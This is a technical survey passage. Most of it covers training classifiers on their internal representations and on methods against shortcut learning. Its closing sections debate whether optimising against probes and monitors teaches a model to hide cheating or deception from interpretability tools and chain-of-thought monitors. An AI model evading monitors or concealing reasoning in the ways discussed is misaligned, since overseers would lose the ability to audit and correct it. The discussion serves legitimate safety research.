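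| Training | Test accuracy | Right answers after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 20.6% |
| Probe loss on each quadrant | 0% | 20.5% |
| Swapped quadrants of the images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training and probe loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training, no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Training the quadrants to encode their digits did not help by itself. Swapping activations helped only when the swaps moved digits between positions, which exposed the later layers to digits in positions where those digits had never occurred. Swapping parts of the images helped nearly as much, without constraining the network's internals.

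The two approaches gave different results on a language task, judging the logical relation between two sentences such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. Geiger and colleagues assigned it to the activations above the first sentence's verb in BERT. When they used layer 6 or later, intervention training brought both task accuracy and accuracy after activation swaps close to 100%. Swapping phrases in the text gave perfect task accuracy but very low accuracy after activation swaps. Only the network trained on interventions computed its answer from the variable in the chosen place, though the other may have computed the same variable somewhere else.

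In a third task, networks followed commands to reach an object in a grid. On commands with unfamiliar combinations involving size, accuracy was 41.7% after standard training, 39.5% with a probe loss, 65.7% with intervention training, and 74.8% with both. On unfamiliar combinations involving colour, the probe loss did slightly better than intervention training (76.9% against 74.1%). When the test required movement in a new direction, even using both methods gave only 14.7% accuracy. All three tasks are synthetic, so the researchers knew a correct causal model in advance.

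### Parts of the network that the swaps miss

The loss does not directly constrain activations that the designers have not assigned to a variable. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in one unit, but two other units hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The extra units cancel out both in normal use and when the first unit takes its value from another input, so the network gives the correct output for every swap in the training loss. But when x = 1, changing only the second unit from 1 to 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

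In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) add a strictness loss to discourage parts of the network that have no role in the intended algorithm from affecting the answer. During training, they also replace the activations of these unassigned parts with activations from another input, and the loss penalises any departure from the base input's correct answer. They used this method to build small transformers with known internal algorithms for testing interpretability tools. In networks trained without the strictness loss, some unassigned parts had a much larger effect than they should have. The loss covers only inputs from the task, so unassigned parts may still affect the answer on other inputs.

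A similar loss can target an unwanted concept without a full causal model. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version of interchange intervention training with the objective

task loss + λ × average of d(y, ỹ),

where y is the original output, ỹ is the output after swapping the activations for an irrelevant variable, and d measures the difference. Swapping b for a cow on grass lowers network B's output from 3 to −1 and leaves A's at 3. With a squared difference, the penalty is 16 for B and zero for A. A gradient penalty measures the effect of a tiny change in the background, whereas this one measures the effect of a complete change.

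### Training on edited reviews

For most tasks, nobody can write a program that gives the right answer after a swap. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) used edited texts instead in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They copied a classifier that rates restaurant reviews from one to five stars, and trained the copy, called the proxy, to show how the rating depends on food, service, noise and ambiance. Each concept has its own slice of a hidden layer in the proxy.

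Suppose a review praises the food and complains about the service, and a person has rewritten it so that the service is good. The proxy processes the original review, but with its "service" slice replaced by the one from another review with good service. The loss compares the proxy's output with the original classifier's output for the rewritten review. Since the swapped slice is the only sign that the service has changed, the proxy has to store what matters about service there.

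The researchers then compared the predicted effect of changing a concept with its actual effect on the classifier's output. For a BERT classifier, the average error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Human-edited texts worked better than existing reviews that had the desired combination of concepts. For a smaller recurrent network, the error was 0.54 with human edits and 0.64 with existing reviews, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier method. The proxies rated reviews about as accurately as the original classifiers, so Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the classifiers with the proxies.

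They also compared the swap loss with a loss that only trained each slice to predict its concept. One review complained of loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the waiters and the pasta. In the proxy trained on swaps, the noise slice counted against a positive rating (−0.98) and the food slice counted towards one (1.11). With only the prediction loss, all four slices had small positive scores, including noise. Supporters of training on interventions would predict this pattern, but this is a single example.

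An existing network can also take the place of a program. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021), a small language model learns to match a larger one both in normal use and when the same swap is made in each. It predicted text better and scored higher on standard language tests than a model trained with ordinary distillation. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to train a model that explains the decisions of a frozen classifier of images and text. In both cases, the training copies the original network's causal structure, including any shortcuts.

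### Concepts as vectors

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, by Rountree, Verma and colleagues, uses neither the program nor the edited inputs. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) needs a list of concepts and labels for at least some of the training examples. Like Kenny and colleagues' earlier wrapper, it keeps a trained network frozen up to its last hidden layer and replaces the final step with one that passes through concepts.

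CCW-Net represents each concept j with a vector Mⱼ instead of a number. A small encoder computes a raw vector v, which the network rescales to a length of

‖v‖² / (1 + ‖v‖²).

A raw length of 5 becomes 0.96 and a raw length of 0.2 becomes 0.04. The concept loss trains the resulting length towards 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The direction is free to represent how the concept appears in context, such as how steeply an aircraft is climbing.

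An attention head then computes each output from a weighted sum of the concept vectors:

output = tanh(w · Σⱼ αⱼVMⱼ + b), with αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Here V is a learned matrix, w is a learned vector, b is a learned number, and sⱼ is a learned linear function of Mⱼ with no constant term. If Mⱼ is zero, VMⱼ is zero, so an absent concept adds nothing to the sum.

Setting one concept's vector to zero can change the other concepts' attention weights. Suppose two concepts have attention scores of 1 and 2. The first has a weight of e/(e + e²), or about 0.27. Zeroing the second concept's vector changes its score to 0, which raises the first concept's weight to e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, nearly three times its original value.

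### Four causal losses

Rountree and colleagues add four losses that constrain what happens when concepts change. Let h be the attention head, M the concept vectors for an input, and h(0) the output when all the vectors are zero. Three differences enter the losses:

- Δ = h(M) − h(0) is the effect of switching on all the concept vectors.
- Δⱼ = h(only Mⱼ switched on) − h(0) is the effect of switching on concept j alone.
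- Δⱼ′ = h(M with Mⱼ replaced by M̃ⱼ) − h(M) is the effect of replacing one vector with M̃ⱼ, a vector of the kind the encoder would produce if the concept's label were reversed.

A separate model, a normalising flow trained on the encoder's vectors, produces M̃ⱼ. It learns how each concept's vectors are distributed, given the label and the input, and can then generate new ones.

The losses, averaged over the training data, are

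necessity = Σ ‖Δⱼ′‖², over absent concepts,

sufficiency = ‖h(0) + Σ Δⱼ − Y‖², summing over present concepts,

independence = ‖Δ − Σ Δⱼ‖², summing over all concepts,

presence = Σ max(0, β‖Δ‖ − ‖Δⱼ‖)², over present concepts,

where Y is the expert's output and β is 1 divided by the number of present concepts. The total objective adds these, each with a weight of 0.1, to the task loss and the concept loss.

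Suppose an aircraft is climbing and pointing ahead of the aircraft it follows, which pilots call lead pursuit. The expert's pitch command is 0.75. The head's command is 0.1 with all vectors at zero, 0.3 with only "lead pursuit" switched on, 0.5 with only "climb", and 0.8 with both. The other vectors are zero throughout. Measured from 0.1, the separate effects are 0.2 for "lead pursuit" and 0.4 for "climb", and the joint effect is 0.7.

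- Sufficiency: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.75)² = 0.0025.
- Independence: (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01.
- Presence: each concept should have an effect of at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. "Climb" does, but "lead pursuit" falls short by 0.15, so the loss is 0.15² = 0.0225.

These losses rest on strong assumptions about how a network should make decisions. The independence loss penalises any decision that depends on a combination of concepts. For example, if an output should be 1 only when two concepts are both present, neither has an effect alone, so the independence loss is 1. The presence loss is based on the assumption that every present concept should have at least an equal share of the effect.

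The necessity loss is odder, because it trains the head to ignore an absent concept even after someone has switched it on. If this training fully succeeded, a person who noticed that the network had missed a concept probably couldn't correct the answer by switching that concept on. Being able to make such corrections is one of the main attractions of a bottleneck.

### Measuring each concept's share

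Rountree and colleagues measure the result with a separate estimator that uses neither the flow nor the zero vectors. It compares two groups of real test inputs whose labels differ in one respect, such as "lead pursuit, climb" and "lead pursuit, dive". For each test input, it finds similar inputs in both groups and builds hybrids that take some concept vectors from one group and some from the other. It then replaces the first group's vectors with the second group's, one unit at a time, with "climb" and "dive" counted as a single unit, and records how much each replacement changes the output. Averaging a unit's effect over every order of replacement gives its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect among its contributors.

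A concept's share is the size of its effect divided by the total size of all concepts' effects. The researchers add up the shares of the present concepts and expect absent concepts to have almost no share.

For aircraft control, the share has a narrower meaning than its name suggests, because the estimator measures a concept's effect only in comparisons where that concept's label stays the same. The effect of "lead pursuit" is therefore the change that its vector causes when the aircraft dives instead of climbing. A high share for the present concepts means that little of this change passes through the vectors of absent concepts. It does not measure how much the output would change if the aircraft used lag pursuit instead of lead pursuit, where lag pursuit means that it points behind the aircraft it follows.

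The driving task has three mutually exclusive concepts, "left", "right" and "straight", so every comparison replaces the concept that is present with another. The estimator then assigns the combined effect of removing one concept and adding the other to the concept that was present.

### Architecture and losses compared

The table shows the share of the effect due to the concepts that are present, averaged over ten training runs. The last row shows what that share would be if every concept had an equal effect.

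| Network | Aircraft control | Driving | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | not tested |
| CCW-Net without the causal losses | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier wrapper | 50.0% | 33.1% | not tested |
| Concept bottleneck model | not tested | not tested | 41.6% |
| Equal effect for every concept | 50% | 33% | 6% |

On aircraft control, the architecture accounts for 38 points of the improvement over the earlier wrapper, and the causal losses account for about 6. The three networks imitated the expert about equally well. Adding the causal losses to the earlier wrapper raised the wrapper's share only to 51.7% and nearly doubled its task error, so the losses helped little without the new architecture.

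On driving, the losses added only 2.3 points, well within the variation between runs. That version of CCW-Net used single-component vectors. Its squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, though both could complete the track. With 16 components, the error fell to 0.0025, but the share of the present concepts was only 75.3% with the losses and 63.5% without them. The losses made more difference with 16 components, perhaps because longer vectors leave more room for unwanted information.

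The bird classifier used no causal losses, so its whole advantage came from the architecture. Rountree and colleagues measured it differently, by setting each concept to absent in turn and recording the change in the output. This measure favours CCW-Net, whose absent concepts are already close to zero. The bottleneck's 41.6% is also better than it looks, because only about 7 of the 112 attributes are present in a typical image, so an average present attribute had roughly ten times the effect of an average absent one. Absence can also be good evidence, since a bird without a crest is unlikely to be a cardinal. The 99.6% concept accuracy is probably too high, because the frozen network had trained on about 80% of the test images.

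The best evidence for the causal losses comes from a test with a placebo, an extra concept that should not matter to the task. On aircraft control, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect without the losses and 28.2% with them. The losses made the network rely much less on a meaningless concept, but did not eliminate that reliance.

### Wrong labels and missing concepts

Rountree and colleagues also corrupted some of the concept labels. For a version of CCW-Net with a wider encoder, 10% label noise lowered the share of the present concepts on aircraft control from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy on the pursuit labels hardly changed (96.4% to 96.2%). On driving, the share fell from 75.3% to 61.8%. The share probably fell because noisy labels stop the encoder from shrinking the vectors of absent concepts to zero. An absent concept whose vector has length 0.1 still counts as absent in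 the accuracy measurement, but the vector can carry information to the head.

Missing labels did much less harm than wrong ones. With labels on only 10% of the data, the share was 93.3% on aircraft control and 77.9% on driving, about the same as with all the labels. A team with a limited budget is therefore better off labeling a small number of examples carefully than a large number carelessly.

The network also worked surprisingly well with a bad concept list. When the researchers merged "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit" into one concept, the present concepts still carried 95.6% of the effect and the task error stayed about the same. The head still needed information about which way the aircraft was pointing, and the directions of the concept vectors presumably carried it. Removing "lag pursuit" lowered the share to 79.9%, again with no increase in task error. A high share can therefore coexist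 with leakage, in which a concept's vector carries information that its name does not describe.

### Choosing the causal model

Intervention training imposes whatever causal structure the designers choose, and they need to choose carefully because several structures can fit the same task. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers five for a language model that adds three numbers, including one for each pair that the model might add first. All five give the right total, but they predict different answers after a swap.

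Training also requires assigning each variable to a part of the network that can compute it. In the grid task, Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to the quadrant directly above it, and layers close to the output did not work. On the language task, early layers gave worse results than later ones.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a learner predict the effects of interventions from experience instead of relying on a supplied causal model. This may reveal which parts of a network matter, but it doesn't specify which concepts the network should use.

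Even a correct causal model may not be enough if the concepts never vary separately. If designers train the cow classifier from scratch and assign "cow-shaped" to one activation, the network can store the background there instead, as it can in a concept bottleneck. It still passes every swap, because the source image's background always matches its shape. This problem didn't arise in the calculation for networks A and B because their layer already represented shape and background separately.

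### Keeping swapped activations realistic

Swaps can also produce activations that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They found measurable shifts of this kind with three common intervention methods.

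Some shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate parts of the network that normally do nothing. In one constructed example, adding the average difference between two classes changed the answer only by activating a hidden unit that was inactive on every natural input, so the change is weak evidence of how the network normally produces its answers.

A network trained to behave well on swapped activations may still fail on real inputs. Suppose it outputs 1.6s + 1.4b, where s is the shape signal and b is the background signal. The output has the right sign for all four combinations of s = ±1 and b = ±1. But a real photograph of a cow on sand might produce a weaker shape signal, such as s = 0.3 with b = −1. The output is then 0.48 − 1.4 = −0.92, and the network fails to detect the cow.

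Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with a loss that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of real activations with the same combination of concepts. They use it to find the directions to swap in a frozen network. In a small synthetic test, the loss cut a measure of the distance between swapped and real activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the share of correct swaps stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes that weren't used to find them. A hidden pathway could still remain despite the smaller distance.

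The loss also needs real examples of the combination that the swap is meant to create. For a cow without grass, designers would need photographs of cows on sand, and they could simply add those to the training set. In the grid task, changing the images in this way came within about three points of training on the network's internals.

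## The case for leaving internal representations out of the loss

Some researchers think that changing the training data, perhaps with a retrained last layer, is usually enough, because ordinary training often produces a layer that already encodes the intended concept. For a cow classifier, this could mean adding photographs of cows on sand, which requires no probe, concept vector or swapped activation. These researchers consider a loss on internal representations unnecessary. Others consider it dangerous, because people need internal measurements to audit a model, and training on those measurements may make them unreliable.

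### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2020, changes how the loss combines errors. Designers first divide the training data into groups by label and unwanted concept, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, other animals on grass and other animals on sand. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead minimises

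max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the network's weights.

Suppose shape is hard to make out, so a network that uses shape has a loss of 0.3 in every group. A network that uses the background has a loss of 0.05 where the background matches the label and 3 where it doesn't. If the background matches in 98% of images, the background network's average loss is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.109, so ordinary training favors it. Its worst-group loss is 3, so Group DRO favors the network that uses shape.

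In practice, every group contributes to each update, with a weight that grows with its past losses. The algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With four equal weights, η = 0.1 and the background network's losses, one update raises the weight of each group with a misleading background from 0.25 to 0.29 and lowers each of the others to 0.21.

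A large network can get around this objective by memorising the few training images in which the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the network then has low training loss in every group but still uses the shortcut on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalise large weights heavily and stop training early. They also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size. With C = 1, a group of 392 images gets an extra 0.05 and a group of 8 gets 0.35, so training gives more weight to the small group. They reported significantly higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but the method needs a group label for every training example.

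### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs fewer labels. Designers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The retraining objective is the average of the group losses, (1/G) Σ_g L_g(w), where G is the number of groups and w denotes the last layer's weights.

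This is enough to repair network B, which outputs s + 2b. On a balanced set, b agrees with the label half the time, so the loss of a network w_s·s + w_b·b is the average of log(1 + e^(−(w_s + w_b))) and log(1 + e^(−(w_s − w_b))). The logistic loss is convex, so for any w_s this average is lowest at w_b = 0. Network B's loss is 0.68, and it falls to 0.31 when w_b is set to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data gave results similar to Group DRO's. They recommend drawing this set from images the network has not trained on. The method can succeed only if the frozen layers still encode the intended concept. If an easier feature has displaced it, as in *What shapes feature representations?*, no choice of last-layer weights would recover it.

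The original method also needs labels for the unwanted concept. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose whitening the activations, which needs no such labels. A penalty on squared weights biases a logistic classifier toward directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight there has a large effect on the score. For the same effect, the penalty is proportional to 1/λ_j, where λ_j is the variance along direction j. If background has a variance of 25 and shape a variance of 1, the penalty for using background is 25 times smaller. Whitening rescales the frozen layer's activations so that every direction has a variance of 1, which removes this advantage.

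On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary retrained last layer by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. Adding it to deep feature reweighting improved the results only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues point out that whitening helps when the unwanted concept is the one with high variance. In their version of MultiNLI, the unwanted concept is the presence of a negation word, which may not have high variance and may even be useful for the task.

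### Using concepts to choose what to mix in

Group DRO and last-layer retraining assume that somebody already knows the shortcut, whereas *Discover and Cure* (DISC; Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) searches for it. DISC uses an image generator to make pictures of many candidate concepts, such as "bed" and "tree", and computes a CAV for each concept. It also clusters the training images of each class, using the activations and predictions of an ordinary network. An "environment" consists of one cluster from each class.

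For each environment j, they compute M_j, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The product v_i · M_j, where v_i is the CAV of concept i, shows how strongly that environment would push each class towards or away from the concept. They take the class with the largest total and measure how much its values vary:

S_i = variance of (v_i · M_j) over the environments.

Suppose the values for "bed" and the class "cat" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, while those for "pointed ears" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45. The variances are 0.127 and 0.002, so DISC treats "bed", the unstable concept, as a likely shortcut. It blends pictures of beds into images of other classes, such as dogs, so that a bed no longer indicates a cat. It repeats the search for unstable concepts and the blending as the network changes during training. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that DISC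 improved on the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object recognition task and 9.6% on a skin-lesion task.

DISC uses the network's internal representations to choose the data, but its loss contains only the classification error. The DISC paper acknowledges that the method can't identify a shortcut that never fails in the training set. An intended concept could also look unstable if it matters more in some clusters than in others.

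### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three corrections based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC deletes the activation's component along a CAV, and RR-ClArC is the gradient penalty of Dreyer and colleagues. They did not test DISC.

The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if the network switches to "smiling" because a watermark became bolder, the correct answer is still "not smiling". CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label and trains the network's last layer on the enlarged set.

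Delzer and Bender used five tasks:

| Task | What should decide | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (computer-generated) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (celebrity photographs) | Facial expression | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond (celebrity photographs) | Hair colour | Sex |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of breast cancer | Colour tint from each hospital's equipment |
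| Follicles (ovarian follicles) | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut held for 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it held for 98% of one class, and the other class was split evenly. Each rare group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, with 1,507 images, kept its weaker natural correlation. On each dataset, all five methods started from the same trained ResNet-18.

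The first number in each cell is the average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent, and the second is worst-group accuracy. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | No correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
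| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
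| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

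CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on four, and RR-ClArC did on three. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. But CFKD adds new data and retrains the last layer, with no loss on internal representations, so its success mostly supports fixing the data.

RR-ClArC provides better evidence for training on internal representations. With the same group labels, it had a higher average than Group DRO on eight of the nine datasets, although the difference was 1.5 points or less on three of them.

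The experiment put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. The balanced sets came from images the network had already trained on, and most contained only 32. The network usually classified all of these correctly before retraining, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. The balanced set for Follicles had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. On that dataset, last-layer retraining came within about a point of CFKD's average accuracy and had the best worst-group accuracy, though the test set had only about 150 images. Rebalancing evidently works much better with more than a handful of counterexamples.

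Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had help from a teacher network, which was trained on a balanced version of the data and stood in for a human expert. With four altered pictures for each original, a human expert would have to judge 4,000 pictures for one of the smaller datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

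### Missing labels and lucky choices

Real datasets rarely have group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which maps the features that influenced each decision and groups similar maps. It recovered nearly all the labels on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% belonged there. It produced no usable labels for Blond, where the images often clustered by background colour instead of by sex.

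Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender marked the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. On Follicles, using the resulting labels instead of the true ones lowered average group accuracy from 82.7% to 76.1% for last-layer retraining, from 79.2% to 73.5% for Group DRO, and from 79.8% to 68.8% for RR-ClArC. The RR-ClArC result was worse than applying no correction.

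Choosing the settings was also unreliable. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender picked the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a rare group has only two validation images, one image changes that average by 12.5 points. A network that classifies half of the rare group correctly has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right.

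This hurt methods with many settings more. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the test images when applied at the sixth layer, but best on the validation images at the first. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings, including a penalty weight that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick a network that had done well only by luck. The study used one architecture and one planted or natural shortcut per dataset, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere.

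### Keeping the measurements for the audit

Critics of training on a model's internals worry that it may make the model harder to interpret afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, warned in 2022 that penalising detected bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) proposes the rule that developers may train on a model's outputs, but never on how it produced them or on what their tools reveal about the process. Developers most need those tools when a model misbehaves in a way that its outputs don't show.

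Suppose network B's layer had a third, unused number, so that it contained (s, b, 0), and a penalty applied to a fixed probe that reads the second number. Training could change the layer to (s, 0, b) and move the output weight of 2 from the second number to the third. The network would still give the same answers, but the probe would no longer detect grass, and an auditor who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

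Mowshowitz extends the rule to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and warns that avoiding direct training on that reasoning is not enough. If developers use a monitor to find tasks on which the model cheats and then repair only those tasks, they may favour kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. A strict reading of the rule would also forbid DISC, which uses internal measurements to decide what the network trains on next.

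Developers also have an incentive to train against a monitor, because doing so quickly makes a model look better. They benefit at once, while much of the harm from losing the monitor may fall on other people later. But even if developers keep the monitor out of training, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its written reasoning, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, also quoted by Mowshowitz, points out.

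### The case for studying the forbidden technique

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that the rule forbids research whose results nobody knows yet. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why internals must be different. Some goals may also be easier to express in terms of internals, such as acting for the right reasons or behaving well for reasons other than being watched.

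The strongest objection in the discussion of Nanda's essay is that developers need a check they have not trained on. Developers who train on outputs can still examine the written reasoning and the activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have nothing deeper left to examine. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools. If training spoils a linear probe, developers may still be able to use a nonlinear probe, a probe for a different concept, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda also doubts that current tools are good enough for losing them to matter much, since Nanda would not trust any existing lie detector for language models.

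This reply depends on the tools failing separately. If one change to the activations defeats all of them, holding some back provides little protection.

Nanda worries about retraining the probe while the network trains, say every 100 steps. With a frozen probe, the network can satisfy the penalty by moving the concept to another direction, where a new probe may find it afterwards. A regularly updated probe follows the concept, which puts more pressure on the network to make it unreadable by any such probe. Nanda therefore expects the updated probe to be more effective in training and more damaging to later audits. One commenter argued that if a fresh probe still works after one round, the next round should be no riskier than the first, but Nanda answered that the pressure accumulates.

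A critic in the same discussion expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work and to assume that it hides nothing until somebody shows otherwise. Nanda sees this as a reason to do the research, because outsiders could test for hidden behaviour even if a company did not. Nanda also thought that companies were unlikely to adopt such methods soon because their training systems would be hard to change, but another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days.

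### Whether gradients reach the representation

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the obvious ways of training language models on their internals, but argues that the danger depends on which parts of a system the training signal can change. Byrnes uses human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to the contents of a belief. Yet people don't generally lose the ability to represent that suffering.

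Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, a belief system represents a plan as a vector z, and a desire system scores it as w · z. An internal measurement reads z and changes the reward, but the reward updates only w. The belief system learns z from prediction errors. No gradient from the measurement reaches z, so nothing directly trains the belief system to hide anything.

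Some methods for image classifiers meet the same condition. Dreyer and colleagues freeze the layers that encode the concept, so their penalty can't move it to another direction. The adversarial encoders of Ganin and colleagues don't meet the condition, because they are trained to make a concept unreadable.

Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested creating one with gradient routing, which limits an update to chosen parameters. But nobody knows whether a competitive model could keep its desires in separate parameters.

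*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes a related distinction that does apply to language models. The essay contrasts two ways of using a probe's score p. Adding λp to the loss gives the gradient

λ · (∂p/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ),

where a is the activation and θ the model's weights. This gradient tells training exactly how to change the activation to lower the score, and a slight rotation may be enough. In reinforcement learning, the score can instead lower the reward R, and the usual update is proportional to

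(R − average R) · ∂ log π/∂θ,

where π is the probability of the text the model produced. Here p is just a number inside R, with no derivative through the probe. Training makes texts with low scores more likely, but it doesn't directly adjust the activations behind them.

Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times and an accurate probe flags 16 attempts as cheating. Nearly all the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. But Byrnes, in a footnote added in February 2026, concedes that if the model happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, training will reward that deception and make it more common. If undetected cheating also earns more reward than honest work, its initial rarity helps only temporarily. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay expects using the probe in the reward to be worse than training on a gradient through it, because the model would learn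 to evade many probes, whereas the gradient would mostly teach it to evade that one probe.

### How hard the measurement is to evade

Byrnes thinks training a language model directly on its internals would be safe if the measurement were thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which seems a long way off. Nanda proposes a weaker condition. Training tends to find the easiest way to reach a low loss, so evading the measurement only has to be harder than learning the behaviour the designers want.

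Suppose the intended solution's task loss is 0.02 higher than the shortcut's, and hiding the shortcut from a probe would add 0.1 to the loss. The intended solution then has the lower total loss. If its task loss is instead 0.5 higher, because the task is nearly impossible to do without cheating, the hidden shortcut has the lower total. In the cow example, networks A and B fit the training images equally well, so even a small increase in loss from hiding would favour A. An agent that can pass its tests only by cheating is a much harder case. This comparison leaves out how easily training can find each solution, and the rotation of a single direction may be very easy to find.

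Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools for use in training, follows a similar principle. It says that many such methods fail because they oppose what the model would otherwise learn through gradient descent, and it aims instead to shape what the model learns from each example.

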